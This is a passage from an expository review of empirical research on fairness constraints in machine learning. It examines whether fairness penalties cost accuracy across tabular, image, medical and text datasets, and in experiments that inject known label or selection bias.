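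In a smaller search in the same study, Islam and colleagues kept the unconstrained model's best settings and varied only λ, which gave 10 networks for each method. On the development sets of Adult and Bank Marketing, none of these networks was both fairer than the unconstrained model and at least as accurate. On COMPAS, one network met both conditions on most, but not all, of the fairness measures.

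They then relaxed the accuracy requirement and picked the most accurate of the fairer networks. The earlier gains from adversarial debiasing disappeared, with test accuracy unchanged on COMPAS and Bank Marketing, and down by 0.2 points on Adult and 0.5 points on Heritage Health. This version of the test somewhat favours the unconstrained model, since the researchers had chosen the settings to suit it. The differential fairness penalty still raised accuracy by 0.3 points on COMPAS and 0.2 on Heritage Health, but several measures of fairness got worse on COMPAS.

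The gains are also small relative to chance. On COMPAS, 0.6 points is about nine people out of 1,444. The standard error of one accuracy figure there is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,444) = 1.2 points

That figure overstates the uncertainty about the difference between two models, because both were tested on the same cases. A test set with many hard cases lowers both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the previous section's formula, √(b + c) / n, which counts only the people for whom exactly one model is correct. Islam and colleagues report each model's accuracy but not how often the models disagreed, so the table below assumes two plausible rates of disagreement.

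| Dataset | Gain in accuracy | Chance variation if models disagree on 5% of cases | Chance variation if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.6 points | 0.59 points | 0.83 points |
| Adult | 0.2 points | 0.18 points | 0.25 points |
| Heritage Health | 0.4 points | 0.17 points | 0.24 points |

The gains on COMPAS and Adult could easily be due to chance. The gain on Heritage Health may be real, but the model there hardly became fairer. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

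### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, gave every method the same number of attempts. They tested four kinds of ordinary model, alone and with each compatible method from a set of five fairness methods, for a total of 20 combinations. They trained each combination with 50 random choices of hyperparameters in each of 11 scenarios, producing 11,000 models. Ten scenarios used the five census tasks, with either four racial groups or two, and the last used a US survey of medical care.

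They measured unfairness by equalized odds, as the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates. They compared every method with group thresholds, and argued that earlier comparisons had disadvantaged thresholds in two ways. Researchers had usually set the thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while letting other methods leave a gap, and had also compared methods built on models of different strength.

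To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt choose the cut-offs that

minimise the error rate, subject to every gap between groups being at most r

A larger r allows a larger gap, so cut-offs can be set to match the gap that a rival method leaves. A second technique, "unprocessing", takes a fair model's scores and chooses the cut-offs again with no limit on the gap. This gives the most accurate decisions that cut-offs can get from those scores.

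The bank example from the first section shows why this helps. The bank's unconstrained model was 77% accurate, and group thresholds lowered that to 75%. Suppose a rival model, trained with a fairness penalty, also satisfies equalized odds and is 76% accurate. The extra percentage point may come from the penalty or from better underlying scores. If unprocessing raises the rival's accuracy to 78%, its scores are better than the bank's, perhaps because it is a stronger type of model. The bank should then apply group thresholds to the rival's scores. If that also gives 76% accuracy, the penalty has no accuracy advantage over thresholds.

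In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one that was most accurate on validation data, and applied group thresholds to it for many values of r. On the test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within the 95% confidence intervals.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this result. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that if a model's scores are close to Bayes-optimal, group thresholds are close to the best possible method under equalized odds. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of census data. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do much worse, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. Their results cover only equalized odds and tabular data, and the confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide. Group thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's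 group at decision time, which may not be possible.

If thresholds on the most accurate model are the best option at every level of fairness, then the best attainable accuracy stays level or falls as fairness improves. A stricter limit on unfairness only narrows the choice of thresholds, so it cannot raise accuracy on the data used to choose them.

Accuracy sometimes stayed almost level because there was little unfairness to remove. When Cruz and Hardt used only the two largest racial groups, the most accurate model's violation of equalized odds was already below 0.01 on the tasks of predicting employment and moving house. On the income task, the violation was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with four.

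### When a fairness method produced the most accurate model

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method produced the most accurate model after unprocessing, with higher test accuracy than unconstrained boosted trees. The correlation remover, which strips out the linear correlation between people's features and their group, did best at predicting employment and travel time. Grid search, which trains many models with different weights on the data, did best at predicting whether people moved house.

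Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation is one reason for the gains. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long as the boosted trees they were built on, because they train many models instead of one. An engineer could use that time to train a larger ordinary model or do more tuning. Cruz and Hardt also mention other researchers' explanations, including that fairness constraints can help when labels contain errors or the test population differs from the training population.

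Computation is less likely to explain the correlation remover's gains, because its training time was of the same order as that of ordinary boosted trees. The number of attempts may matter more, since 250 of the 300 models based on boosted trees in each scenario used a fairness method. If fairness methods had no effect on accuracy, they would be expected to produce the most accurate model on about four of the five tasks. They did so on three, so this count is not evidence that fairness methods raise accuracy.

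These winning models were not necessarily fair either. Cruz and Hardt had reset the models' cut-offs for accuracy alone. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack and colleagues found that the correlation remover made boosted trees much less fair when they predicted income in Alabama.

### What remains under equal effort

Equal tuning also shrinks the differences between fairness methods. Han and colleagues found that HSIC, a penalty that measures how strongly a model's output depends on group membership, offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but they used a single set of training hyperparameters for each dataset. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh and colleagues tested the same seven fairness methods and seven datasets with seven combinations of network design, learning rate and batch size. On the Adult dataset, two other methods matched or beat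 HSIC under some settings. When they compared only the best models from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

A new method can therefore look better than other methods just because the settings suit it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers images, also notes that many studies report gains while keeping core training settings fixed. Ganesh and colleagues mainly compared fairness methods with one another, so their results are weaker evidence on whether any of them improves on an ordinary model. With default settings, they found a clear trade-off between demographic parity and accuracy on Adult, COMPAS and a larger census dataset, but no apparent trade-off on many of the other datasets.

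Even with good tuning, whether a fairness-trained model gains or loses accuracy can depend on the comparison model. Across 120 census tasks, one setting of Kenfack and colleagues' fairness-trained model was both more accurate and fairer than logistic regression. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, its settings improved fairness by 32% to 75% but reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. A lender that now uses logistic regression would improve both accuracy and fairness by switching to the fairness-trained model, but it would gain more accuracy by switching to TabPFNv2.5.

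What survives best is the finding that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in fairness. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, look for the fairest of these by changing how much each group counts during training. If L_g is the average loss in group g and w_g its weight, they train the model to

minimise Σ w_g · L_g(θ)

and then adjust the weights to make the trained model as fair as possible on a chosen measure. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation runs inside another. The method never settles for a model that could serve one group better without serving another worse, as measured by the training loss. Tanji and colleagues show that an ordinary unfairness penalty can produce such wasteful models, so part of the accuracy lost under a penalty may be avoidable.

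They tested the method on 102 census datasets with logistic regression, dividing people by sex. They measured individual unfairness, which grows when people with similar outcomes but from different groups receive different scores.

| Method | Test accuracy | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Bilevel method | 76.28% | 0.295 |
| Equal weight for each group | 76.37% | 0.343 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 76.33% | 0.337 |
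| Training on one group only | 75.85% | 0.318 |

Compared with equal weights, the bilevel method reduced unfairness by 14% and accuracy by 0.09 points, a loss too small to matter to most lenders. Tanji and colleagues call such differences minor compared with the standard deviations, which are about 12 points. But the standard deviation mostly shows that some of the 102 datasets are harder to predict than others, so even a loss of five points on every dataset would look minor beside it. The small average difference is better evidence that the loss is minor, and a paired comparison on each dataset would be better still.

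Fairness constraints and penalties could still plausibly improve accuracy when data are scarce and the unconstrained model overfits, as in the COMPAS experiment. To show that they do, researchers would have to try as many configurations of the unconstrained model as of the fair one, including several dropout strengths, and compare the two on the same test cases over many splits.

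## Results on images, text and clinical records

Nearly all the experiments so far used tables that list a few facts about each person. Models of images and text are much larger, usually start from a network already trained on other data, and can often reproduce every label in their training data. A fairness penalty may therefore affect them differently.

### Seven image datasets with equal tuning

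In 2026, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduced NH-Fair, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Four contain photographs of people. Two contain images of skin conditions, and the task is to recognise the malignant ones. The seventh, Waterbirds, shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and the backgrounds stand in for demographic groups.

The researchers compared an unconstrained model with 13 alternatives, most of them fairness interventions. They tried 100 to 200 hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset, and averaged the final results over five runs. Unlike Islam and colleagues, they therefore tuned the unconstrained model about as thoroughly as the fairness methods.

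They also chose carefully which model to keep. Among the unconstrained models, they picked the one closest to an ideal point at which each group gets the best score that any of the models achieved for it. For every other method, they looked for models that beat this one in both groups and kept the one with the smallest gap between the groups. They accepted a model that made a group worse off only if no model beat the unconstrained one in both groups.

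After this tuning, most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform the unconstrained model. The table shows two methods that use an unfairness penalty and one that was not designed for fairness. GapReg adds a gap between the groups, such as the gap in positive predictions, to the training loss. MCDP penalises the largest local difference between the groups' score distributions. RandAugment applies random rotations, shifts and similar changes to the training images. Scores are AUROC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others.

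| Dataset and task | Unconstrained | Random augmentation | GapReg | MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair | 86.6% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| UTKFace: gender | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| FairFace: seven racial categories | 66.8% | 68.4% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| Facet: visible face | 67.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| HAM10000: malignant lesion | 88.4% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| Fitzpatrick17k: malignant condition | 89.7% | 91.3% | 89.6% | 91.7% |
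| Waterbirds: type of bird | 85.6% | 86.1% | 86.5% | 86.0% |

GapReg scored lower than the unconstrained model on six of the seven datasets, and MCDP did on four. MCDP's score fell most where it removed the most unfairness. On CelebA, it narrowed the gap in positive predictions between women and men from 32.8 points to 6.9, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points. On HAM10000, it narrowed the gap between younger and older patients from 17.8 points to 0.4, and AUROC fell by 5.4 points. About 86% of the lesions in HAM10000 are benign, so a model that called almost all of them benign would also have hardly any gap, and the penalised model may have been close to doing this.

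Random augmentation raised the score on all seven datasets. If it made no difference, that would happen about once in 128 times. The only individual gains that clearly exceed the variation between runs are those on FairFace and Fitzpatrick17k, about 1.6 points each. Augmentation mostly helped both groups. It raised the worse-off group's score on six datasets but narrowed the gap between the groups' scores on only two.

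These augmentation results are good evidence that accuracy and the worse-off group's results can improve together, but not that a fairness constraint improves accuracy, because augmentation imposes no such constraint. Augmentation is also hard to apply to tabular data. A rotated photograph of a mole still shows the same mole, but there is no equally safe way to alter a borrower's income.

A preliminary experiment in the NH-Fair study comes closer to testing the constraint itself. The researchers combined data augmentation with three fairness methods on two datasets. One of these methods, GroupDRO, gives more weight in training to the group with the highest loss.

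| Training method | UTKFace, accuracy | UTKFace, gap | HAM10000, AUROC | HAM10000, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 93.2% | 2.3 points | 89.1% | 5.0 points |
| With GapReg | 91.4% | 1.6 points | 85.6% | 4.9 points |
| With MCDP | 92.9% | 1.7 points | 87.3% | 3.4 points |
| With GroupDRO | 92.9% | 1.6 points | 87.1% | 3.4 points |

On UTKFace, augmentation with MCDP or GroupDRO beat the plain unconstrained model on both accuracy and fairness. Compared with augmentation alone, all six combinations had a smaller fairness gap and a lower score. Several of these differences are within the variation between runs, but all are in the direction of an ordinary trade-off. Any extra benefit the penalties had against overfitting did not show once the network already had augmentation.

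The most promising fairness method was FSCL, which trains the network to give similar representations to images of the same class from different groups. On five of the seven datasets, it raised both the overall score and the worse-off group's score and narrowed the gap between groups. Those gains were about as large as the variation between runs, but the losses on the other two datasets, 1.0 point on CelebA and 1.3 on FairFace, were much larger than that variation.

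The results most favorable to the alternatives came from Waterbirds, where 10 of the 13 were more accurate than the unconstrained model and the best reached 90.3%. In the training images, the background often indicates the type of bird, and one background is about three times as common as the other, whereas the two are equally common in the test images. In theory, a fairness constraint can raise accuracy when the mix of cases changes between training and testing. The NH-Fair researchers suspect that such artificial correlations are easier to remove than real differences between groups of people, and they advise against relying on this dataset in fairness research.

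### Equality by making every group worse off

A smaller gap between groups can be misleading. On HAM10000, GapReg reduced the difference in AUROC between the two age groups from 4.1 points to 3.1, which counts as an improvement in fairness. But AUROC fell for both groups, from 84.7% to 82.6% for the worse-off group and by more for the better-off group. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by lowering the better-off group, but here the worse-off group's performance fell too.

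Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in a range of fairness methods for image models. They trained networks on CelebA to predict attributes such as eyeglasses, and compared results for images labelled male and not male. The existing methods generally improved equal opportunity and equalized odds, but all of them lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest accuracy.

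The explanation starts from a standard way of splitting a model's error into three parts. Noise (N) is error that no model could avoid, because similar cases have different labels. Bias (B) here means error from a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance (V) is error from accidents of the particular training sample. The gap in error between groups A and B is then

|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

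For a simple model on a dataset such as COMPAS, noise and bias make up most of the error. Both show up in the training data, so a penalty on training errors has something to work with. A large image network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which leaves

gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

Variance appears only on new images. On the training images, the network makes almost no errors in either group, so it already satisfies equalized odds and the penalty has almost nothing to correct.

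The methods may have improved fairness on new images by making the networks worse in general. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random also satisfies equalized odds, so anything that degrades a network, such as noise in its training, can shrink the gap. The argument doesn't cover demographic parity, which a perfect model can violate, so a penalty for violating it can still change a model's predictions on the training data.

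*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down follows from the usual goal of maximising accuracy while enforcing equality, because lowering performance for the better-off group is often the most accurate way to meet a fairness measure. It names two exceptions, when the search for the best model fails and when the model is not flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

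One remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

Levelling down can't improve worst-group accuracy, but this measure ignores how far ahead the other groups are. Zietlow and colleagues created extra training images by blending existing ones that share a label. With 10,000 original images, average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in equal opportunity widened from 23.2 points to 24.7. Whether that model is fairer depends on which measure one prefers.

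The choice of groups also matters. The researchers split people by sex and by whether they had the attribute, which produced four groups, some of them very small. They used all 160,000 training images and blended more images for whichever group was doing worst. The trade-off returned with these rare groups, as worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

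Ordinary augmentation did well here, as it later did in NH-Fair. In one comparison, RandAugment raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, while the blended images raised it to 89.6%. Using both raised it to 90.3%.

### Medical images and patient records

Lowering a model's accuracy for every group is especially hard to defend in medicine, where it means more missed diagnoses. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten other algorithms on ten datasets of medical images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. None of the ten algorithms significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUROC, on the AUROC of the worst-off group or on the gap between groups.

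The result was the same for models tested on images from a different source, such as chest X-rays from another hospital. Some methods that had ranked above ordinary training on familiar data ranked below it on the new data. SWAD had the best average rank for both overall and worst-group AUROC. It averages many versions of a network from different points in its training and does not use demographic groups.

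"Not significantly better" is a weaker claim than "no better", because a small benefit could have gone undetected. The smallest dataset has 110 scans, and a test that compares 11 algorithms at once detects only large, consistent differences.

Zong and colleagues did improve worst-group AUROC significantly without a fairness method, by changing how they chose which trained model to keep. Engineers usually keep the one with the best overall score. Zong and colleagues instead took the models where no group could gain without another losing, and kept the one with the best score for the worst-off group. Overall AUROC was not significantly worse. Models with similar overall performance evidently differed in fairness on medical images as well as on tabular data.

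The result on patient records was more negative. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They used three databases, the largest with about 8 million patients. They tested six unfairness penalties, each at ten strengths, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute.

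The penalties usually reduced the unfairness they targeted, but they also nearly always reduced performance within groups. In predicting readmission at Stanford's hospitals, for instance, one penalty almost eliminated the differences in predicted risk between age groups but greatly lowered AUROC for all of them. Another penalty, at its highest strength, made the violation of equal opportunity between women and men, which it was meant to reduce, larger than it was with no penalty.

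Part of the loss may come from uneven tuning, because Pfohl and colleagues tried 50 configurations of the unconstrained network and then reused the best settings for every penalised one. However, the Stanford data seem a good place for a penalty to reduce overfitting, since they have about 540,000 features for 199,000 patients. Training already guarded against overfitting by stopping once results on held-out patients no longer improved.

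### Biographies and court cases

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested fairness methods on two text classification tasks. The first was to identify which of five medical occupations a short biography describes, with gender as the protected attribute. The second was to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, with cases grouped by whether the state was Eastern European. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

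| | Biographies | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, unconstrained | 88.1% | 83.5% |
| Macro-F1, fairness methods | 87.6–87.9% | 83.9–84.9% |
| Gap between groups, unconstrained | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Gap between groups, fairness methods | 1.0–4.2 points | 0.5–3.0 points |

On the court cases, every fairness method raised performance and widened the gap between groups. The best one penalises overconfident predictions and uses no information about groups. It raised macro-F1 from 83.1% to 84.2% for Eastern European states and from 83.3% to 87.1% for the others. This is the reverse of levelling down, because both groups gained, but the model would look less fair if judged by the gap alone.

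Brandl and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from uneven class sizes. Nearly two thirds of the training cases concern the right to a fair trial, and a method that keeps the model from assigning too high a probability to the common answer can help with the rare ones. The test set also has only 500 cases, so the gain for the smaller group probably comes from a few decisions.

The researchers got a much larger gain from biographies selected to be misleading. In this training set, every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. An ordinary model learned to rely on words such as "she" and "Mrs", and its macro-F1 on realistic biographies was 46% for men and 35% for women. When they replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones, macro-F1 rose to 82% for both. Removing a false clue can improve accuracy, but few real datasets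 are this extreme.

*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) reports a small loss of accuracy on a larger set of biographies covering 28 occupations. The accuracy of BERT, an older language model, fell from 94.0% to between 93.3% and 93.7%, depending on which of three interventions was used. The paper gives one of these results as 99.3% in one place and 93.3% in another, so the figures deserve some caution.

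NH-Fair also tests two fairness interventions on CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Each intervention lowered CLIP's score on five of the seven image datasets. The largest loss was 4.6 points, on FairFace, and the few gains were all below half a point.

### Noisy labels and rare classes

The strongest positive result comes from a setting where some classes are rare and many training labels are wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, 2023) started with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They removed photographs until the largest class was 10, 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest, then mislabeled 20% or 50% of the rest. They did the same with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The test set had correct labels and the same number of photographs in each class.

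At the 100-to-1 ratio, the rarest class in CIFAR-10 has 50 photographs. If 20% of all labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly across classes, about 40 of those photographs keep their correct label, but about 275 from other classes receive the rare label. A network trained only to match the labels has little chance of learning what the rare class looks like, and it can reach a low loss without doing so.

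The penalty discourages the network from neglecting any type of image. Wei and colleagues divided the photographs into groups by appearance, since the labels were unreliable, and trained the network to

minimise L(θ) + λ · Σᵢ |Pᵢ − P|

where Pᵢ is the average probability that the network gives to the recorded labels in group i, and P is the same average over all photographs. A group that falls far behind raises the penalty. The researchers also show, for a simple two-class example, that training under such a constraint on noisy and unbalanced data leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier.

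With two groups, one common and one rare, the penalty raised an ordinary network's accuracy in all 24 settings tested. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 14.3 points, with a median of about 2.2. The largest gain came in a setting where ordinary training had almost failed, reaching only 4.8% accuracy, so it reflects the weakness of the comparison model more than the effect of the penalty.

A better comparison is with logit adjustment, an established method for rare classes that corrects the network's scores for how common each class is. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and the 100-to-1 ratio, where mislabelled photographs were more likely to get the label of a common class, the results were:

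| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% |
| With the fairness penalty | 65.1% |
| With logit adjustment | 68.2% |
| With both | 72.2% |

Adding the penalty to logit adjustment could therefore improve on logit adjustment alone, but in one CIFAR-100 setting adding it lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 41.2%.

The gains were smaller when the label errors came from human annotators. The penalty raised the accuracy of ordinary training in 17 of 18 such comparisons, always by less than four points. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with real label errors, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.0% at the default penalty strength. The best of seven strengths gave 73.1%, and two of the seven lowered accuracy slightly.

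For most of these results, Wei and colleagues report the highest test accuracy a network reached during training. Picking that point requires the test labels, so the accuracies are somewhat too high both with and without the penalty. The CIFAR test sets also have equal class sizes, which favours any method that gives more weight to rare classes.

The groups in these experiments are types of image, not groups of people. The result would carry over to a demographic group only if that group were rare and often mislabelled in the training data, and the test data had correct labels and enough members of the group to affect overall accuracy.

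## Experiments that add known bias to the training data

Wei and colleagues introduced the label errors themselves, so they could score their networks against the correct labels. Other researchers apply the same design to groups of people. They start with data they treat as fair, distort the training part in a known way, train models on it with and without an intervention, and test the models on undistorted data.

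The researchers can then score every model against both the distorted and the undistorted labels. If an intervention lowers accuracy on the distorted labels but raises it on the undistorted ones, the apparent loss came from the bias in the labels. They can also vary the type and amount of distortion, which nobody can do with bias that is already in a dataset. However, somebody has to decide which data count as fair.

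### The same models on two sets of labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, generated one dataset from scratch, with true labels and features that did not depend on a person's group. For the other, they treated the reoffending labels in COMPAS as correct and generated biased labels from them. Reoffending rates in COMPAS differ between groups, so they also made a version in which they dropped cases to equalise the rates.

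They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the biased labels and compared it with three fair versions, all aimed at demographic parity. One used reweighing. Another added a penalty on the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, p̄_A and p̄_B:

minimise L(θ) + λ · (p̄_A − p̄_B)²

The last version, which was new, applied the same penalty to a separate set of people with no recorded outcomes. This is possible because the penalty depends only on their features and group. The researchers measured performance with a weighted F1 score, averaged over ten generated datasets or ten splits of COMPAS.

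In one test on the equalised COMPAS data, Wick and colleagues set the label-bias parameter to 0.25 and varied how strongly the two penalised models enforced parity. As the models became fairer, their F1 fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the correct ones. The plotted scores lie roughly between 58% and 65%, so these changes amount to a few points.

They then varied the amount of label bias. When tested against the correct labels, the fair models did better than the ordinary one, and their lead grew as the bias increased. But on the COMPAS data with unequal reoffending rates, the fair models did worse when label bias was low and overtook the ordinary model only when it was large enough.

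To see why, suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans, and the biased labels wrongly record b% of group B as defaulting. A model that reproduces those labels perfectly is wrong about b% of group B. A model that accepts 50% of group B, to match group A, is wrong about at least 10%. Parity can therefore raise accuracy only if b is more than 10.

Selection bias gave a different result. Wick and colleagues kept some label bias and also reduced the number of positive cases from the protected group in the training data. The ordinary model became unfair to that group. The models trained with reweighing or with the penalty on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, which Favier and colleagues later explained theoretically. The model trained with the penalty on people without recorded outcomes kept acceptance rates almost equal and was more accurate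 than the ordinary model on both sets of labels.

That is a clear gain from an unfairness penalty, but the comparison is uneven because the ordinary model had no access to data on the people without recorded outcomes, who came from the undistorted population. In the published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, one reviewer called it a critical limitation that the method assumes these extra data are fair. Another noted that the generated datasets were very small and that earlier researchers had already simulated label bias. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

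### How much data the theory needs

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can recover the best rule from biased data, but they assumed unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how many cases this recovery takes in practice. They simulated people with three features, placed 20% of them in group B, and gave each group its own rule for who is qualified. They flipped 40% of all labels at random, then deleted a share of group B's positive cases from the training data.

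They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters on these data, with and without an equalized odds constraint. They repeated this 50 times and measured how often the constrained model made the same decision as the best rule. Because 40% of the labels are random errors, the best rule is only 60% accurate. A model that matches it on a share s of cases therefore has an expected accuracy of 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), which gives the last column below.

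| Training cases | Agreement with the best rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | 56.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | 58.8% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | 59.6% |

These figures are averages over all amounts of deletion. With 300 training cases and 90% of group B's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only about 64% of group B. This is expected, because only about three positive cases are then left in group B for estimating its true positive rate, which the constraint relies on.

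With 3,000 cases, the unconstrained model came closer to the best rule whenever 20% or fewer of group B's positives were missing. With 30,000 cases, the constrained model was closer at almost every level of deletion. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical applications have too little data or too little bias for the theorem to help. But their 40% error rate makes learning unusually hard, and fewer cases would probably be enough with cleaner labels. Full recovery is also a strict test, because the model trained on 3,000 cases is within about 1.2 points of the best possible accuracy.

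More data does not help if the theorem's assumptions are false. Akpinar and colleagues kept 30,000 training cases, deleted 40% of group B's positives, and made 80% of group A and 50% of group B qualified. The constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of group B, which is worse than tossing a coin. The best rule itself breaks the constraint when base rates differ, as in the example of the thousand applicants.

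The constraint also failed when the groups had different rates of label error. If 40% of labels are wrong in group A and 10% in group B, the best rule appears to have a true positive rate of 60% in group A and 90% in group B. The rule therefore looks unfair even though it treats both groups correctly, and the constraint pushes the model away from it. Agreement in group B fell as its error rate moved away from group A's, even when group B had the cleaner labels.

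This failure is consistent with Blum and Stangl's finding that equalized odds cannot repair mislabelled successes. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) similarly concludes, from its own theory and experiments, that enforcing parity without accounting for label errors can do harm. Its experiments also use artificial errors.

Akpinar and colleagues also set one feature to zero for some members of group B. The constrained model performed well until the feature was missing for the whole group, when agreement dropped to 63.5%. The drop was probably due to the missing information, which a fairness constraint cannot replace, and not to the constraint itself. The parameters they published imply that the best rule using only the other two features would agree with the full rule on about 63% of group B.

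### Four ways to distort student records

These generated people are much simpler than real ones. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) therefore distorted real records in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They used one dataset of school students taking a Portuguese course and two of students taking online courses, one in science and technology and one in social science. The task was to predict who would pass. They chose these data because male and female students pass at similar rates, and they treated male students as the disadvantaged group.

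| Dataset | Students | Male | Passed | Male pass rate minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| School, balanced | 532 | 50.0% | 81.2% | 0 points |
| Online, science and technology | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| Online, social science | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

The researchers made the balanced version by removing girls who had passed until the two groups were the same size and had the same number of passes. They then applied four distortions, each at intensities from 0 to 1:

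- Label bias lowers the marks of male students, adds some random noise and then applies the usual pass mark. On a scale from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.2 takes two marks off every male student.
- Random selection removes male students at random.
- Self-selection also removes male students, but those with low marks are more likely to go. The researchers compare it to a job for which less qualified women hesitate to apply while equally qualified men do not.
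- Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed.

They compared eight procedures with an unmitigated model, trained without any intervention. Reweighing and massaging change the training data. Massaging uses a ranking model to find borderline cases, then changes some labels from fail to pass in the disadvantaged group and from pass to fail in the other, until both groups pass at the same rate. "Unawareness" withholds the students' gender from the model. The other five adjust a finished model: equalized odds adjustment, calibrated equalized odds, and three versions of reject option classification, aimed at demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds. The study extends *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), in which the same researchers gave guidance on reweighing, massaging and unawareness.

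None of the eight procedures trains a model under a fairness constraint or an unfairness penalty. Legast and colleagues excluded such training because, according to Favier and Calders, it can make a model select the weakest members of a group over stronger ones. Legast and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about fairness interventions in general, but only indirect evidence about constraints and penalties.

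### Why the best rule can look like the worst

With label bias in the science and technology course, the reject option versions for demographic parity and equal opportunity performed best of all the procedures on the undistorted labels. On the distorted labels, both seemed to do poorly on accuracy and equalized odds. Massaging, unawareness and equalized odds adjustment looked good on the distorted labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the undistorted ones.

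A simplified version of this course shows how accuracy can mislead in both directions. Suppose 82% of students are men, marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and the model can predict marks perfectly. Everyone with at least 50 deserves to pass, but in the distorted labels men pass only if they have at least 70.

| Model | Men pass at | Women pass at | Accuracy, distorted labels | Accuracy, undistorted labels |
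|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 70 | 50 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Unaware of gender | 70 | 70 | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct rule | 50 | 50 | 83.6% | 100% |

Most students with marks between 50 and 70 fail because most of them are men, so without gender as an input, the model applies the men's harsher pass mark to women too. This closes the gap between the groups' pass rates, but only by holding women to the same unfair standard. On the distorted labels, this model scores far better than the correct rule.

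If men were 12% of the students, as in the social science course, most students with marks between 50 and 70 would pass. The unaware model would then learn the correct rule, and its accuracy on the undistorted labels would rise from 97.6% to 100%. Legast and colleagues likewise found that unawareness reduced accuracy only where label bias affected most of the dataset.

Selection bias produces a similarly misleading gap even when every label is correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women pass, and that malicious selection removes half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed. That leaves 25 passes among 75 men and 50 among 75 women. A model that predicts every outcome correctly has a gap of 33 percentage points in predicted pass rates on this sample, although it has none among all 200 students.

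For the science and technology course with malicious selection, four methods (reweighing, unawareness and two versions of reject option classification) improved both accuracy and fairness on the undistorted test set. On the distorted test set, they had lower accuracy and did not improve demographic parity. Legast and colleagues found that, under selection bias, the best procedures had accuracy and parity scores on the distorted data that stayed closest to the unmitigated model's.

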